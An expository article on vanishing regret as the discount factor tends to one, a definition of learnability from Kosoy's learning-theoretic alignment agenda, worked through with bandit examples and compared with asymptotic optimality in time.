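# Vanishing regret as the time-discount approaches one as a definition of learnability

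## Regret, discounting and the planning horizon

An agent's regret is the reward it misses because it does not know its environment in advance. Under the vanishing-regret definition of learnability, an agent can learn a set of possible environments if its regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrinks towards 0 in every one of them as the agent plans further and further ahead. The definition comes from the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want) that Vanessa Kosoy first set out in 2018.

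The agenda aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy's overview of its state in 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares the hoped-for theory to cryptography, because researchers could prove that an AI design is aligned within a model but would then have to check that the model's assumptions hold in practice. Without a theory, they would have to guess how far experimental results extend to larger systems and new situations. The guarantees they look for are mostly upper bounds on regret, which limit how far an agent falls short of the best possible behaviour, as scored by the reward. A regret bound is therefore partly a guarantee of alignment, but only if the reward expresses what people want. The bound also shows how fast an agent learns, as well as what it can learn. Speed matters because an AI that has to learn human values needs to get enough information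 to do so in a practical amount of time.

### Environments, policies and priors

The setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts to collect reward. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, and a reward between 0 and 1 scores the result. The agenda mostly concerns a single run that never ends or resets.

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird in front of three levers. Each lever releases seeds with a different probability when the bird steps on it, and the bird cannot see these probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. One policy is to always step on lever 3, though this is a poor policy.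 Another is to step on the lever with the best record two thirds of the time and choose at random otherwise.

The bird's levers form a multi-armed bandit, an environment where the outcome of a step depends only on the action at that step. Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the name comes from slot machines, where a gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and has to try them before settling on the best. In a Markov decision process, the environment also has a state, which the agent sees and can change. What happens next depends only on the current state and action. Suppose that each lever always gives a reward, unless the bird also stepped on it last time, in which case it gives a reward half the time. The state is then the last lever visited, and the bird does best by switching levers at every step.

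A hypothesis class is the set of environments the agent is prepared to learn. For the bird, it might contain every way of assigning a payout probability to each of the three levers. A prior weights each environment in the class by how likely it seems before the first observation. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward averaged over the prior.

In a smaller case, the bird has two levers. Lever A gives seed half the time, and the bird knows this. Lever B either always gives seed or never does, so the hypothesis class has two members, with prior weights of 10% on "always" and 90% on "never". A single try of lever B reveals which is true. Whether the Bayes-optimal policy includes that try depends on the discount factor, which expresses how much the bird cares about future seeds.

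A guarantee for a hypothesis class covers only the members of that class, and much of the agenda's recent work is about this restriction. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that the assumption that the class contains the true environment breaks down when the environment includes other agents as complex as the learner. They instead let each hypothesis describe the environment only in part, and compare the learner with the best result that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. A related framework, infra-Bayesianism, applies the same worst-case reasoning to agents in general. It is still mostly theory, though Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, present a first proof-of-concept implementation for simple decision problems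 without states. These changes affect what counts as a hypothesis, but the learner must still have low regret under every hypothesis. This requirement is easiest to explain with ordinary, fully specified environments.

### Discounted reward and the horizon

Over an endless run the rewards usually add up to infinity, whatever the agent does, and the totals then give no way to rank one policy above another. Discounting solves this by giving less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward n steps ahead has weight γⁿ. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines the utility of a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on as

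U = (1 − γ) Σ γⁿ rₙ = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The factor 1 − γ at the front sets the scale. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so without the factor a run with reward 1 at every step would have utility 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. Much of the mainstream literature uses that unscaled form. For example, *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) uses values anywhere between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so utility is a weighted average of the rewards and lies between 0 and 1 when they do. This is needed for letting γ approach 1, because otherwise the scale would grow without limit and even a tiny shortfall per step would look enormous.

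The discount factor γ can be read more concretely as the probability that the run continues after each step. The run then reaches the reward n steps ahead with probability γⁿ, which is the weight that discounting gives that reward. The agent does not know when the run will end, but the expected length is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the horizon. Murphy gives the example of an agent that acts every tenth of a second, for which γ = 0.95 means a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) even classifies discounted problems as finite-horizon problems with a random end, which people often mistake for infinite-horizon ones.

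The horizon is 100 steps at γ = 0.99, 1,000 at 0.999 and 10,000 at 0.9999. Steps beyond the horizon still carry weight. The first N steps carry a share 1 − γᴺ of the total, and when N equals the horizon, γᴺ is close to 1/e, or 0.37, for any γ near 1. Steps within the horizon therefore carry about 63% of the weight. Steps within twice the horizon carry about 86%, and those within three times the horizon about 95%.

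*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction ε of the weight. With ε at 1%, this is 459 steps for γ = 0.99 and 46,050 for γ = 0.9999, in both cases about 4.6 times the horizon. An agent with a fixed γ looks equally far ahead no matter how long it has been running.

If the bird never tries lever B, its expected utility is 0.5. If it tries lever B once, then with probability 0.1 it finds a lever that always pays and has a utility of 1. With probability 0.9 it gets nothing on the first step and goes back to lever A, for a utility of 0.5γ. The expected utility of trying is thus 0.1 + 0.45γ, which exceeds 0.5 when γ is above 8/9, that is, when the horizon is longer than nine steps. The Bayes-optimal policy changes at that point even though the levers and the prior stay the same. This is why the agenda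 uses families of policies, with one policy for each discount factor.

### Regret, normalized and cumulative

The regret of a policy in an environment, at a given γ, is the highest expected utility that any policy achieves there minus the policy's own expected utility. Regret lies between 0 and 1 because no policy beats the best one and all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Some texts, including the bird primer, count losses instead of rewards, which reverses the subtraction but doesn't change the regret.

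If lever B always gives a reward, the policy of trying it once has no regret. If it never does, the trial loses half a seed in expectation, and the regret is 0.5(1 − γ), which is 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.00005 at γ = 0.9999. The expected loss from the trial stays the same as γ increases, but the agent has longer to use what it learned. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives the general intuition that the agent has more time to explore as γ approaches 1, because a given number of exploratory steps takes up a smaller share of the planning horizon.

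The policy of never trying lever B has an average regret of only 0.05, because its regret is 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, which the prior weights at only 10%. But if the bird is in the environment where lever B always gives a reward, it loses half of what it could have had, however long the horizon. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the same objection to relying on Bayes-optimality alone, since a policy may do well on average over many possible universes, but we live in only one. Learnability therefore requires regret to vanish in every environment in the class. This is impossible for some classes, because they contain actions that permanently destroy future reward.

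Most of learning theory instead measures regret as the total reward lost over T steps. Kosoy and Pathak, for example, define regret for bandits as T times the best guaranteed reward per step, minus the learner's expected total reward. Normalized regret is converted to a total by dividing by 1 − γ, which is the same as multiplying by the horizon T = 1/(1 − γ). A normalized regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/2), or 1/√T, therefore becomes a total of order √T. More generally, (1 − γ)^a becomes T^(1−a). In a footnote, Kosoy converts a normalized bound of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) to a cumulative bound of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), or T^(3/4).

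With all constants set to 1, the two rates look like this:

| γ | Horizon T | Regret (1 − γ)^(1/2) | Reward lost, √T | Regret (1 − γ)^(1/4) | Reward lost, T^(3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 32 | 0.18 | 178 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |

Further down the table, normalized regret falls while the total loss rises. Normalized regret tends to 0 exactly when the total loss grows more slowly than the horizon. Learning theorists call this sublinear regret, and Kosoy treats it as the standard way to formalize the claim that an agent learns its environment. The bird with two levers is an unusually easy case, since its total loss is never more than half a seed. If the levers release seeds at random, the bird needs many tries to tell them apart, and its loss grows with the horizon. For the bandits that Kosoy and Pathak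 study, every learner's worst-case loss is at least of order √T, and their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

The conversion is exact for discounted reward. For a plain sum over T steps it holds only to an order of magnitude, because the sum counts every step up to T fully and ignores later ones, while discounting reduces the weight gradually and leaves 37% of the total weight beyond the horizon. Researchers still convert between the two. Zamir and colleagues, for example, set γ = 1 − 1/T to treat an average-reward problem over T steps as a discounted one.

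The same paper uses a quantity called γ-regret, which is easy to confuse with Kosoy's regret. At each step, γ-regret compares the agent's reward with (1 − γ) times the best discounted value available from the agent's current state. A mistake that leads to a bad state therefore stops counting against the agent once it is there, because later comparisons start from that state. Kosoy's regret compares whole runs from the first step, so an early mistake counts for as long as its consequences last. Zamir and colleagues concede that γ-regret can look like the weaker notion, but value it because it allows sublinear bounds without special assumptions about the environment.

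A real agent has one discount factor, or at most a few, and runs for a finite time. The limit γ → 1 describes an endless series of agents with longer and longer horizons. Regret can tend to 0 along that series while still being close to 1 at γ = 0.9999, so a guarantee in the limit does not by itself show that regret will be low in a finite run. That also depends on how fast regret falls, and the exponent alone is not enough to judge whether a rate is good. In the table, T^(3/4) is about three times √T at a horizon of 100 and ten times √T at 10,000, but the table leaves out the constants. These depend on such things as the number of hypotheses and states, and they can outweigh the difference in exponents at any horizon of practical interest.

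## The definition and what it requires

Written out in full, a hypothesis class H is learnable if

there exists a policy family {π_γ} such that, for every environment μ in H, Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

Here Reg(π_γ, μ, γ) is the normalized regret of π_γ, the policy that the family assigns to γ, in environment μ at discount factor γ.

The definition requires one family of policies to work for every environment in the class. If the family could be chosen separately for each environment, it could consist of the best policies for that environment, and every class would count as learnable. For the same reason, a class with only one environment is always learnable.

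The definition fixes the environment before taking the limit, so regret might fall below 0.01 at a horizon of a thousand steps in one environment and a billion steps in another. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* points out that the policies in the family also don't have to be optimal in any environment. The bird that tries lever B once still learns its class of environments, even though it does slightly worse than the best policy at every discount factor if the lever never gives a reward.

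### An example with two arms

Consider a bandit with two arms that pay random rewards between 0 and 1. The better arm pays more on average, by a gap Δ. The agent knows neither the averages nor which arm is better. Under a simple policy called explore-then-commit, the agent pulls each arm m times and then pulls the one with the higher observed average forever.

While exploring, the agent pulls the worse arm m times and loses Δ on average each time. No step has more than 1 − γ of the total weight, so exploration adds at most (1 − γ)mΔ to the regret. The agent may then commit to the worse arm, which costs at most Δ over the rest of the run. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages of independent outcomes stray from their expected values, limits the probability of this mistake to exp(−mΔ²). In total,

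regret ≤ (1 − γ)mΔ + Δ·exp(−mΔ²).

Suppose that Δ is 0.2 and m is 200. The risk of committing to the wrong arm adds 0.2 × e⁻⁸, or about 0.00007, to the regret bound. At γ = 0.9999, exploration adds 0.004, so the regret is at most about 0.004. At γ = 0.99, exploration adds 0.4 and the bound is useless, since even an agent that always pulls the worse arm has a regret of only 0.2. The policy itself also performs poorly at γ = 0.99, because the 400 exploratory pulls carry 98% of the total weight. An agent that alternates between the arms while exploring has a regret of about 0.1, roughly the same as if it chose at random forever.

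If m stays at 200 as γ approaches 1, the regret from exploration vanishes but the risk of committing to the wrong arm doesn't. For a gap of 0.02, the bound on the regret from that risk is about 0.018, nearly the whole gap. The bound may be loose, but the actual regret doesn't vanish either. If each arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, there is always some chance that the worse arm does better over 200 pulls of each, and the agent never corrects the mistake. So m has to grow as γ → 1, but more slowly than the horizon, so that (1 − γ)m still tends to 0. Any such choice of m makes regret vanish for every gap.

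An agent that knew the gap could choose m to minimize the bound. For a gap of 0.2 at γ = 0.9999, it would pull each arm about 150 times, giving a bound of 0.0035. But the class contains bandits with every possible gap, and the same family has to work for all of them. One choice that doesn't depend on the gap is m = (1 − γ)^(−2/3), rounded up. Exploration then adds about (1 − γ)^(1/3)Δ, which is at most (1 − γ)^(1/3). The other term, Δ·exp(−mΔ²), is small for small gaps, where a mistake loses little reward, and for large gaps, where a mistake is unlikely. It is largest at Δ = 1/√(2m), where it equals about 0.43/√m, or 0.43(1 − γ)^(1/3). The regret is therefore at most about 1.43(1 − γ)^(1/3) for every gap.

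| γ | Bound for Δ = 0.2 with m = 200 | m = (1 − γ)^(−2/3) | Bound for Δ = 0.2 with this m | Bound for any gap with this m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 22 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 | 0.040 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0041 | 465 | 0.0093 | 0.066 |

At γ = 0.9999, the general choice of m gives a bound more than twice as high as m = 200 does for a gap of 0.2, because the agent explores more than that gap requires. It needs the extra pulls in case the gap is smaller. A regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/3) is a total loss of order T^(2/3) over the horizon T, which is worse than the √T of the best bandit algorithms. Learnability requires only that the regret go to zero as γ approaches one, however slowly.

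### From single environments to sets of environments

The definition goes back at least to Kosoy's 2017 post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent in this post knows neither its environment nor its reward function, but it can let an adviser who knows both choose an action. Each member of the class is therefore an environment and a reward function, and one policy family must achieve vanishing regret for all these pairs. Kosoy calls the family a metapolicy and indexes it by a time scale t, roughly the horizon, so the limit is t → ∞ instead of γ → 1. The post uses geometric discounting mostly to simplify notation, and Kosoy notes that more or less all the results carry over to other forms of discounting.

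The 2017 version also lets the environment change with t. Kosoy included this option for environments that contain other agents, whose horizons grow along with the learner's. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* restates the definition but rules out hypotheses that mention the discount factor. One example is a hot stove that burns the agent a certain number of times and then starts turning things to gold. If that number is proportional to the horizon, the agent has to spend a large part of its life getting burned to find out whether the stove will ever make gold.

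Suppose the stove burns the agent for half a horizon before it can yield gold, and each step gives a reward of 0 if the agent is burned, 0.5 if it doesn't touch the stove, and 1 if it gets gold. If the gold is real, touching the stove from the start has a utility of about 0.61, so an agent that never touches it has a regret of 0.11. If there is no gold, an agent that touches the stove for half a horizon and then gives up has a regret of 0.20. These figures barely change as γ approaches 1. No policy family can make regret vanish in both cases, even though the agent can stop touching the stove at any time.

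Matolcsi concludes that such hypotheses would break the definition. The definition technically still makes sense for them, as the 2017 version shows, but a longer horizon no longer gives the agent more time to learn relative to the time it needs. If the number of burns grew only as the square root of the horizon, the fraction of the horizon taken up by the test would shrink to zero, and this problem would disappear.

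Kosoy made a bigger change in 2018 by extending the definition to hypotheses that describe the environment only in part. Matolcsi shows that under the ordinary definition, an agent can learn its whole hypothesis class and still fail badly outside it. Suppose that one of two actions is better whatever the agent observes, and that the class contains all bandits with observations 0 and 1. The agent takes the worse action until the observations first fail to alternate between 0 and 1, then takes the better action forever. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, and the agent takes the worse action fewer than three times on average, so its regret tends to 0 throughout the class. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, which is not a bandit, the agent takes the worse action forever.

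Kosoy's 2018 version replaces each environment with an incomplete model, a convex set Φ of environments. Such a set can express a partial claim, for example that an arm pays out between 40% and 60% of the time. A class of incomplete models is learnable if there is a policy family such that, for every Φ in the class,

max_π min_{μ∈Φ} E_{μ,π}[U_γ] − min_{μ∈Φ} E_{μ,π_γ}[U_γ] → 0 as γ → 1,

where E_{μ,π}[U_γ] is the expected utility of policy π in environment μ. The formula compares the highest utility that any policy can guarantee under the model with the utility that the learner guarantees. The worst environment for the learner may differ from the worst one for the best policy. If each model contains a single environment, the formula reduces to the ordinary definition.

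Suppose that under a model, arm A pays out between 40% and 60% of the time and arm B between 30% and 90%. Arm A has the better guarantee, so an agent that always pulls it has no regret under this model, even if arm B actually pays out 90% of the time. This standard is weaker than regret against the true environment, but the guarantee holds in every environment that fits the model, including those too complex for the agent to describe in full. But it doesn't prevent every failure outside the class. Matolcsi finds that an agent can learn all the bandits of this partial kind and still be misled by the alternating pattern.

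Later restatements mostly change the form. Matolcsi uses losses instead of rewards, so the worst case is a maximum, and assumes that the agent knows the loss function from the start. The introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began in 2025, also uses losses. Its post on classical reinforcement learning calls learnable classes "non-anytime learnable", because the agent may have a different policy for each discount factor. The post also extends the term to priors, calling a prior learnable if some policy family has vanishing regret on average over it.

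For incomplete models, the sequence uses crisp causal laws. According to *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability*, such a law assigns to each policy a closed convex set of probability distributions over infinite histories, and regret compares the worst expected losses over these sets. Policies in this part of the sequence are deterministic, so an agent can act at random only by using a random number generator in the environment, which the environment may be able to influence.

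### Why Bayes-optimal agents learn every countable learnable class

The definition does not mention a prior or give a method for finding a family of policies that learns the class. Proposition 1 of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides a method for countable classes. If such a class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it for any prior that gives every member a positive weight.

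To prove this, let wᵢ be the prior weight of μᵢ, and let {π_γ} be some family that learns the class. The family only has to exist, even if nobody knows what it is. A policy's average regret is the sum over all i of wᵢ times its regret in μᵢ.

1. The average regret of π_γ tends to 0. For any small number ε, the first N members carry all but ε/2 of the prior weight if N is large enough. The remaining members add at most ε/2 to the average, because regret is never more than 1. In each of the first N environments, regret falls below ε/2 once γ is close enough to 1. Since N is finite, there is a point beyond which this holds in all of them, and the average regret is then below ε.

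2. The average regret of the Bayes-optimal policy tends to 0 as well. Average regret equals the average of the best achievable utilities minus the policy's own average utility. The best achievable utilities don't depend on the policy, so the policy with the highest average utility also has the lowest average regret. At each γ, the Bayes-optimal policy therefore does at least as well on average as π_γ.

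3. The regret of the Bayes-optimal policy tends to 0 in every environment. Regret is never negative, so wᵢ times the regret in μᵢ is at most the average regret. The regret in μᵢ is then at most the average regret divided by wᵢ. As wᵢ is positive and doesn't change with γ, this tends to 0.

*Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves the same result by contradiction, starting from a Bayes-optimal family that fails to learn the class. As written, that proof takes the limit of the family's regret in each environment, but the regret of a family that fails to learn may oscillate without converging. The direct argument doesn't have this problem, and the proof by contradiction still works if it uses a sequence of discount factors along which the regret stays high.

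The argument works only for countable classes because no prior can give a positive weight to each of uncountably many environments, such as all bandits whose payout probabilities are real numbers. Any family of policies whose average regret tends to 0 learns the class, even if the policies aren't exactly Bayes-optimal. This is useful because computing a Bayes-optimal policy is usually intractable, while there are practical algorithms with low regret. Matolcsi also proves the converse, that the average regret of any family that learns the class tends to 0. The same three steps also work for incomplete models, with worst-case utilities in place of expected ones.

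Kosoy describes the proposition as a "frequentist" justification for Bayesian agents. Frequentist statisticians judge a method by how well it works under each possible truth, without assuming that some truths are more likely than others. Learnability is a standard of this kind because regret has to vanish in every environment. Critics often object that a Bayesian agent's choices are only as good as its prior. For a countable learnable class, the proposition answers this objection in the limit, because two Bayes-optimal agents with very different priors will both learn the class as long as each prior gives every member nonzero weight. Bayes-optimal agents can therefore learn any countable class that some other method can learn.

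The prior can still make a large difference at any given horizon. If the bird assigns probability p to lever B always paying, its Bayes-optimal policy tries lever B only when the horizon is longer than (1 − p)/p steps. That threshold is nine steps for a probability of 10%, 999 steps for 0.1%, and about a million steps for one in a million. Kosoy also notes that the speed of convergence depends on the prior. This matters for safety if an adversary can influence part of the prior, and the 2017 post leaves open how much damage that could do.

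### Which classes are learnable

All classes of bandits are learnable. Matolcsi proves this for countable classes and says the proof is not hard to extend to all classes with a more flexible policy than explore-then-commit. Under this policy, the agent mostly takes the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them. By the law of large numbers, the best action eventually has the best average, and the exploratory steps take up a vanishing share of the horizon.

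The next class on Matolcsi's list consists of partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs, with finitely many states. In a POMDP, the environment has a hidden state that changes in response to the agent's actions, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. Matolcsi's theorem also requires the POMDPs to be communicating, which means that the agent can reach any state from any other with probability 1, so it can recover from every mistake. Matolcsi's rule of thumb is that a class is learnable if no mistake made in a short time does too much harm in any environment in the class.

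The theorem requires both finitely many states and communication between them. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* shows that every environment is a Markov decision process if each possible history counts as a separate state. But there are infinitely many histories, and an agent can never return to an earlier one, so describing an environment this way doesn't make it learnable.

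Both results have counterparts for incomplete models. In an infra-bandit, each action has a convex set of possible probability distributions over observations. The theory models the worst case as an adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks a distribution from the set at each step. Murphy can mislead the agent by making a bad arm give high rewards for a while, but Matolcsi shows that the same policy as for ordinary bandits still works. Suppose arm A has the best guarantee, v per step. Whatever Murphy does, arm A's average reward will almost certainly end up at about v or higher. If Murphy lets another arm's average fall below that, the agent switches away from it. The agent therefore gets at least about v per step in the long run, which is all the definition requires. Kosoy's master's thesis, which Kosoy summarizes in a post, studies regret for a related infra-Bayesian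 generalization of linear bandits.

Kosoy has also proved that infra-POMDPs with finitely many states are learnable if they are communicating, meaning that the agent can reach every state with probability 1 whatever Murphy does. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, a later post in the introductory sequence, calls infra-POMDPs supra-POMDPs and shows that every crisp causal law is equivalent to one. The construction stores the whole history in the state, as it does for ordinary environments, so it doesn't extend Kosoy's theorem to every law.

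The same post has an example that falls outside the theorem. A conservation group decides each year whether to protect a population of Sumatran tigers from poaching. The annual probability of local extinction is 6% with protection and between 8% and 20% without it, depending on conditions the group can't easily measure. In this model, extinct populations never return, so the states don't communicate. The regret bounds that the post reports for models with fully visible states rely on the state returning to its starting point after a set number of steps.

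The main theorem of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers some environments where mistakes are permanent, by giving the agent an adviser. The agent acts alone when it expects the loss to be small, and otherwise lets the adviser choose and learns from the choice. Any countable class of environments and reward functions is learnable if the advisers are reliable enough. An adviser can make mistakes, but its tendency to avoid harmful actions has to grow faster than t^(2/3) on Kosoy's scale as the horizon t grows. When reward depends only on the latest action and observation, an adviser meets this condition if it chooses actions at random with probabilities that rise exponentially with their immediate reward. In general, though, the condition implies that the adviser in some sense knows the true environment, and Kosoy calls the assumption unrealistically strong.

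## Why the limit is taken in the discount and not in time

Kosoy's definition compares many agents, one for each discount factor. Asymptotic optimality in time, a common criterion in the theory of reinforcement learning, instead requires a single agent with a fixed discount factor to eventually behave as well as possible. But an agent can meet this criterion and still lose almost all the discounted reward it could have obtained.

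### Optimal behaviour in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, measure the value of a policy from the current step t onward. With a fixed γ, this is Kosoy's normalized utility, computed as if the run began at step t.

The gap at step t is the highest expected value that any policy could achieve from the agent's current history, minus the agent's own expected value. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap tends to 0 as t grows in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over the first n steps tends to 0 as n grows. Under the weak form, the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to 0. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a form for random environments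 and policies, in which the expected gap must tend to 0.

Suppose one arm of a bandit always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and a policy pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Leike uses this policy to show that low regret doesn't imply that the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value vanishes over time. The total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, but the gap is at least 1 − γ at each bad step, so the policy is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal. Its regret by Kosoy's measure is about 0.01 at γ = 0.999 and tends to 0 as γ approaches 1.

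Lattimore and Hutter apply their criterion to a class that contains every deterministic environment a computer program could simulate. They prove that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, for geometric or any other computable discounting. Leike notes that the proof covers only deterministic policies.

The proof starts with an environment in which the action "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. At γ = 0.99, a run of 29 downs takes up about a quarter of the total discount weight. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can't keep making such runs, so after some step T it never makes one. A second environment is identical until T, but 29 downs in a row after T unlock a reward of 1 for every later down. Because the policy never makes the run, its rewards are the same in both environments and can't be used to distinguish them. In the second environment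 its value is at most 0.5, while an agent that always chose "down" would have a value of about 0.75.

The weak form is achievable with geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that acts optimally for the first environment on a fixed list that agrees with everything observed so far. At step t, it also starts a burst of log t random actions with probability 1/t. With natural logarithms, these bursts take up about 95 of the first million steps. They have to grow longer because some rewards appear only after a long series of unrewarded actions. But they reach 100 steps, the horizon at γ = 0.99, only after about 3 × 10⁴³ steps.

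No computer could run this policy, because no program can always find the first matching environment. Nor could a computer run any other deterministic policy that is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class. If a program can compute a policy's next action, another program can simulate an environment that gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other.

No agent can achieve even the weak form if its horizon grows in proportion to the time it has been running. This happens, for example, if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)). To find every hidden reward, the agent has to explore for a whole horizon repeatedly, and each exploration takes up a fixed share of the run so far.

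### Ten wasted horizons

Suppose γ is 0.999, so the horizon is 1,000 steps, and an agent chooses between an arm that always gives a reward of 1 and an arm that always gives 0. It chooses at random for 10,000 steps and pulls the good arm from then on. Its gap is 0 at every step after the 10,000th, so it is asymptotically optimal even in the strong sense. But only about 0.005% of the discounted weight (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) falls after step 10,000, so the agent's regret is 0.49998, compared with 0.5 for an agent that chooses at random forever.

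Leike describes the time-based criteria as tail events, which don't depend on any finite part of the run. An agent can therefore be "arbitrarily lazy", wasting a million steps or any other finite number, and still meet them. He sees a tension between such criteria and discounting, which gives the present more weight than the future, and would prefer finite guarantees if they were possible without further assumptions. Lattimore and Hutter also concede that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

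Kosoy's definition rules out a family of policies in which every agent acts at random for ten horizons, because its regret stays near 0.5 for every γ. A family in which every agent acts at random for 10,000 steps can still satisfy it, because those steps carry only 1% of the total weight at γ = 0.999999, and their share tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The definition therefore also allows a fixed number of wasted steps, but only once γ is close enough to 1 that they carry little of the weight.

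This problem came up in a discussion under *Modeling the Capabilities of Advanced AI Systems as Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, a post listed as new in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's September newsletter (MIRI, 2016). The post proposed modeling an advanced AI as an agent that works through many separate episodes. Statistical learning theory gives good bounds on the performance of an agent with so many examples to learn from. Kosoy worried that such an agent couldn't take long-term consequences into account, and suggested treating whole policies as the arms of a bandit. The agent would follow one policy for about a horizon, score it by the total reward, and then choose again.

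The author objected that an agent that explores for the rest of its horizon is exploring for most of the time it cares about. With γ = 0.999 and only ten policies to choose from, trying each once takes about 10,000 steps, which leaves 0.005% of the discount weight for all later steps.

Kosoy answered that the agent was asymptotically optimal in a sense close to the weak form. If it switched to some other policy at a random step among the first t, its expected gain would tend to 0 or less as t grew. But Kosoy conceded that this was "much too weak" for a safe AI, because the agent would take far too long to learn, and said that a safe AI should perform well within its first horizon. The author replied that this had been the objection.

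In a 2018 discussion of the new learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy told the same critic that the agenda looks for optimality that is asymptotic in the discount parameter. Kosoy wrote that asymptotic optimality in time gives up most of the utility, as the critic had pointed out in their earlier discussion. Vanishing regret does meet the demand for a good first horizon, but only for γ close enough to 1. Most of the discount weight lies within the first horizon, so an agent that wastes that horizon can't have low regret.

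### How a Bayesian agent gets stuck

Asymptotic optimality in time also conflicts with Bayesian planning. At a fixed discount factor, an agent that is unsure of its environment may find that its best plan is to settle for a worse option forever. The bird with a horizon of less than nine steps does this by never trying lever B.

Leike gives an example with many arms. The agent knows that one arm yields slightly less than 1. One of the others yields 1 and the rest yield nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose the known arm yields 0.995 and there are ten others, each equally likely to be the best. Trying them in turn means missing 4.5 rewards from the known arm on average, and finding the best one gains 0.005 per step.

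At γ = 0.99, the search has an expected utility of 0.956, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the known arm forever. The gap stays at 0.005 per step however long the agent runs. At γ = 0.9999, the search has an expected utility of 0.9996, so the agent searches. The Bayes-optimal policy switches from the known arm to the search at a horizon of about 900 steps.

If rewards are random, even an agent that explores may stop too soon because of bad luck. Suppose lever A pays half the time, and lever B pays either 60% or 20% of the time, with equal prior probability. Each failure of lever B halves the odds that it is the better lever. At γ = 0.99, if B fails on its first six tries, the expected loss from a seventh try exceeds the expected gain, even if that one try would settle which lever is better.

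A lever that gives a reward 60% of the time fails six times in a row with probability 0.4⁶, or 0.4%, so the bird has at least that chance of giving up on the better lever forever. At γ = 0.9999, by the same calculation, giving up takes twelve failures in a row, which have a probability of about 0.002%. The chance of a permanent mistake can shrink as γ approaches 1, but at any fixed γ it stays above 0 no matter how long the bird lives.

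Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter explain that this refuted Hutter's conjecture about AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal for a prior over all such environments. Orseau calls the cause the "good enough effect". The agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and more exploration isn't worthwhile, so it doesn't detect later changes in the environment.

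The effect already appears in a much smaller class. Suppose lever A always gives half a seed. Lever B either gives nothing until step k and a whole seed from then on, or never gives anything. The bird assigns probability 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to k = 1, 1/8 to k = 2, and so on.

If lever B gives no reward at step s, the odds are 2ˢ to 1 against it ever giving one, and another try is worthwhile only if the horizon is longer than 2ˢ steps. A bird with a horizon of 100 steps never tries it again after any failure at step 7 or later. If lever B starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the bird never finds out, and from then on its value is 0.5 at every step when it could be 1. A different prior could make the bird keep trying for longer, but as long as the prior gives some weight to "never", the remaining probability of a later change eventually becomes too small to justify another try.

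But this class is learnable in Kosoy's sense. A policy that tries lever B at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it gives a reward will discover the change before step 2k. If lever B never gives a reward, the number of wasted tries grows only as the logarithm of the horizon. Proposition 1 of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* implies that the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class too, because it is countable. The bird keeps trying lever B for longer when the horizon is longer, and for each k there is a horizon beyond which it discovers the change.

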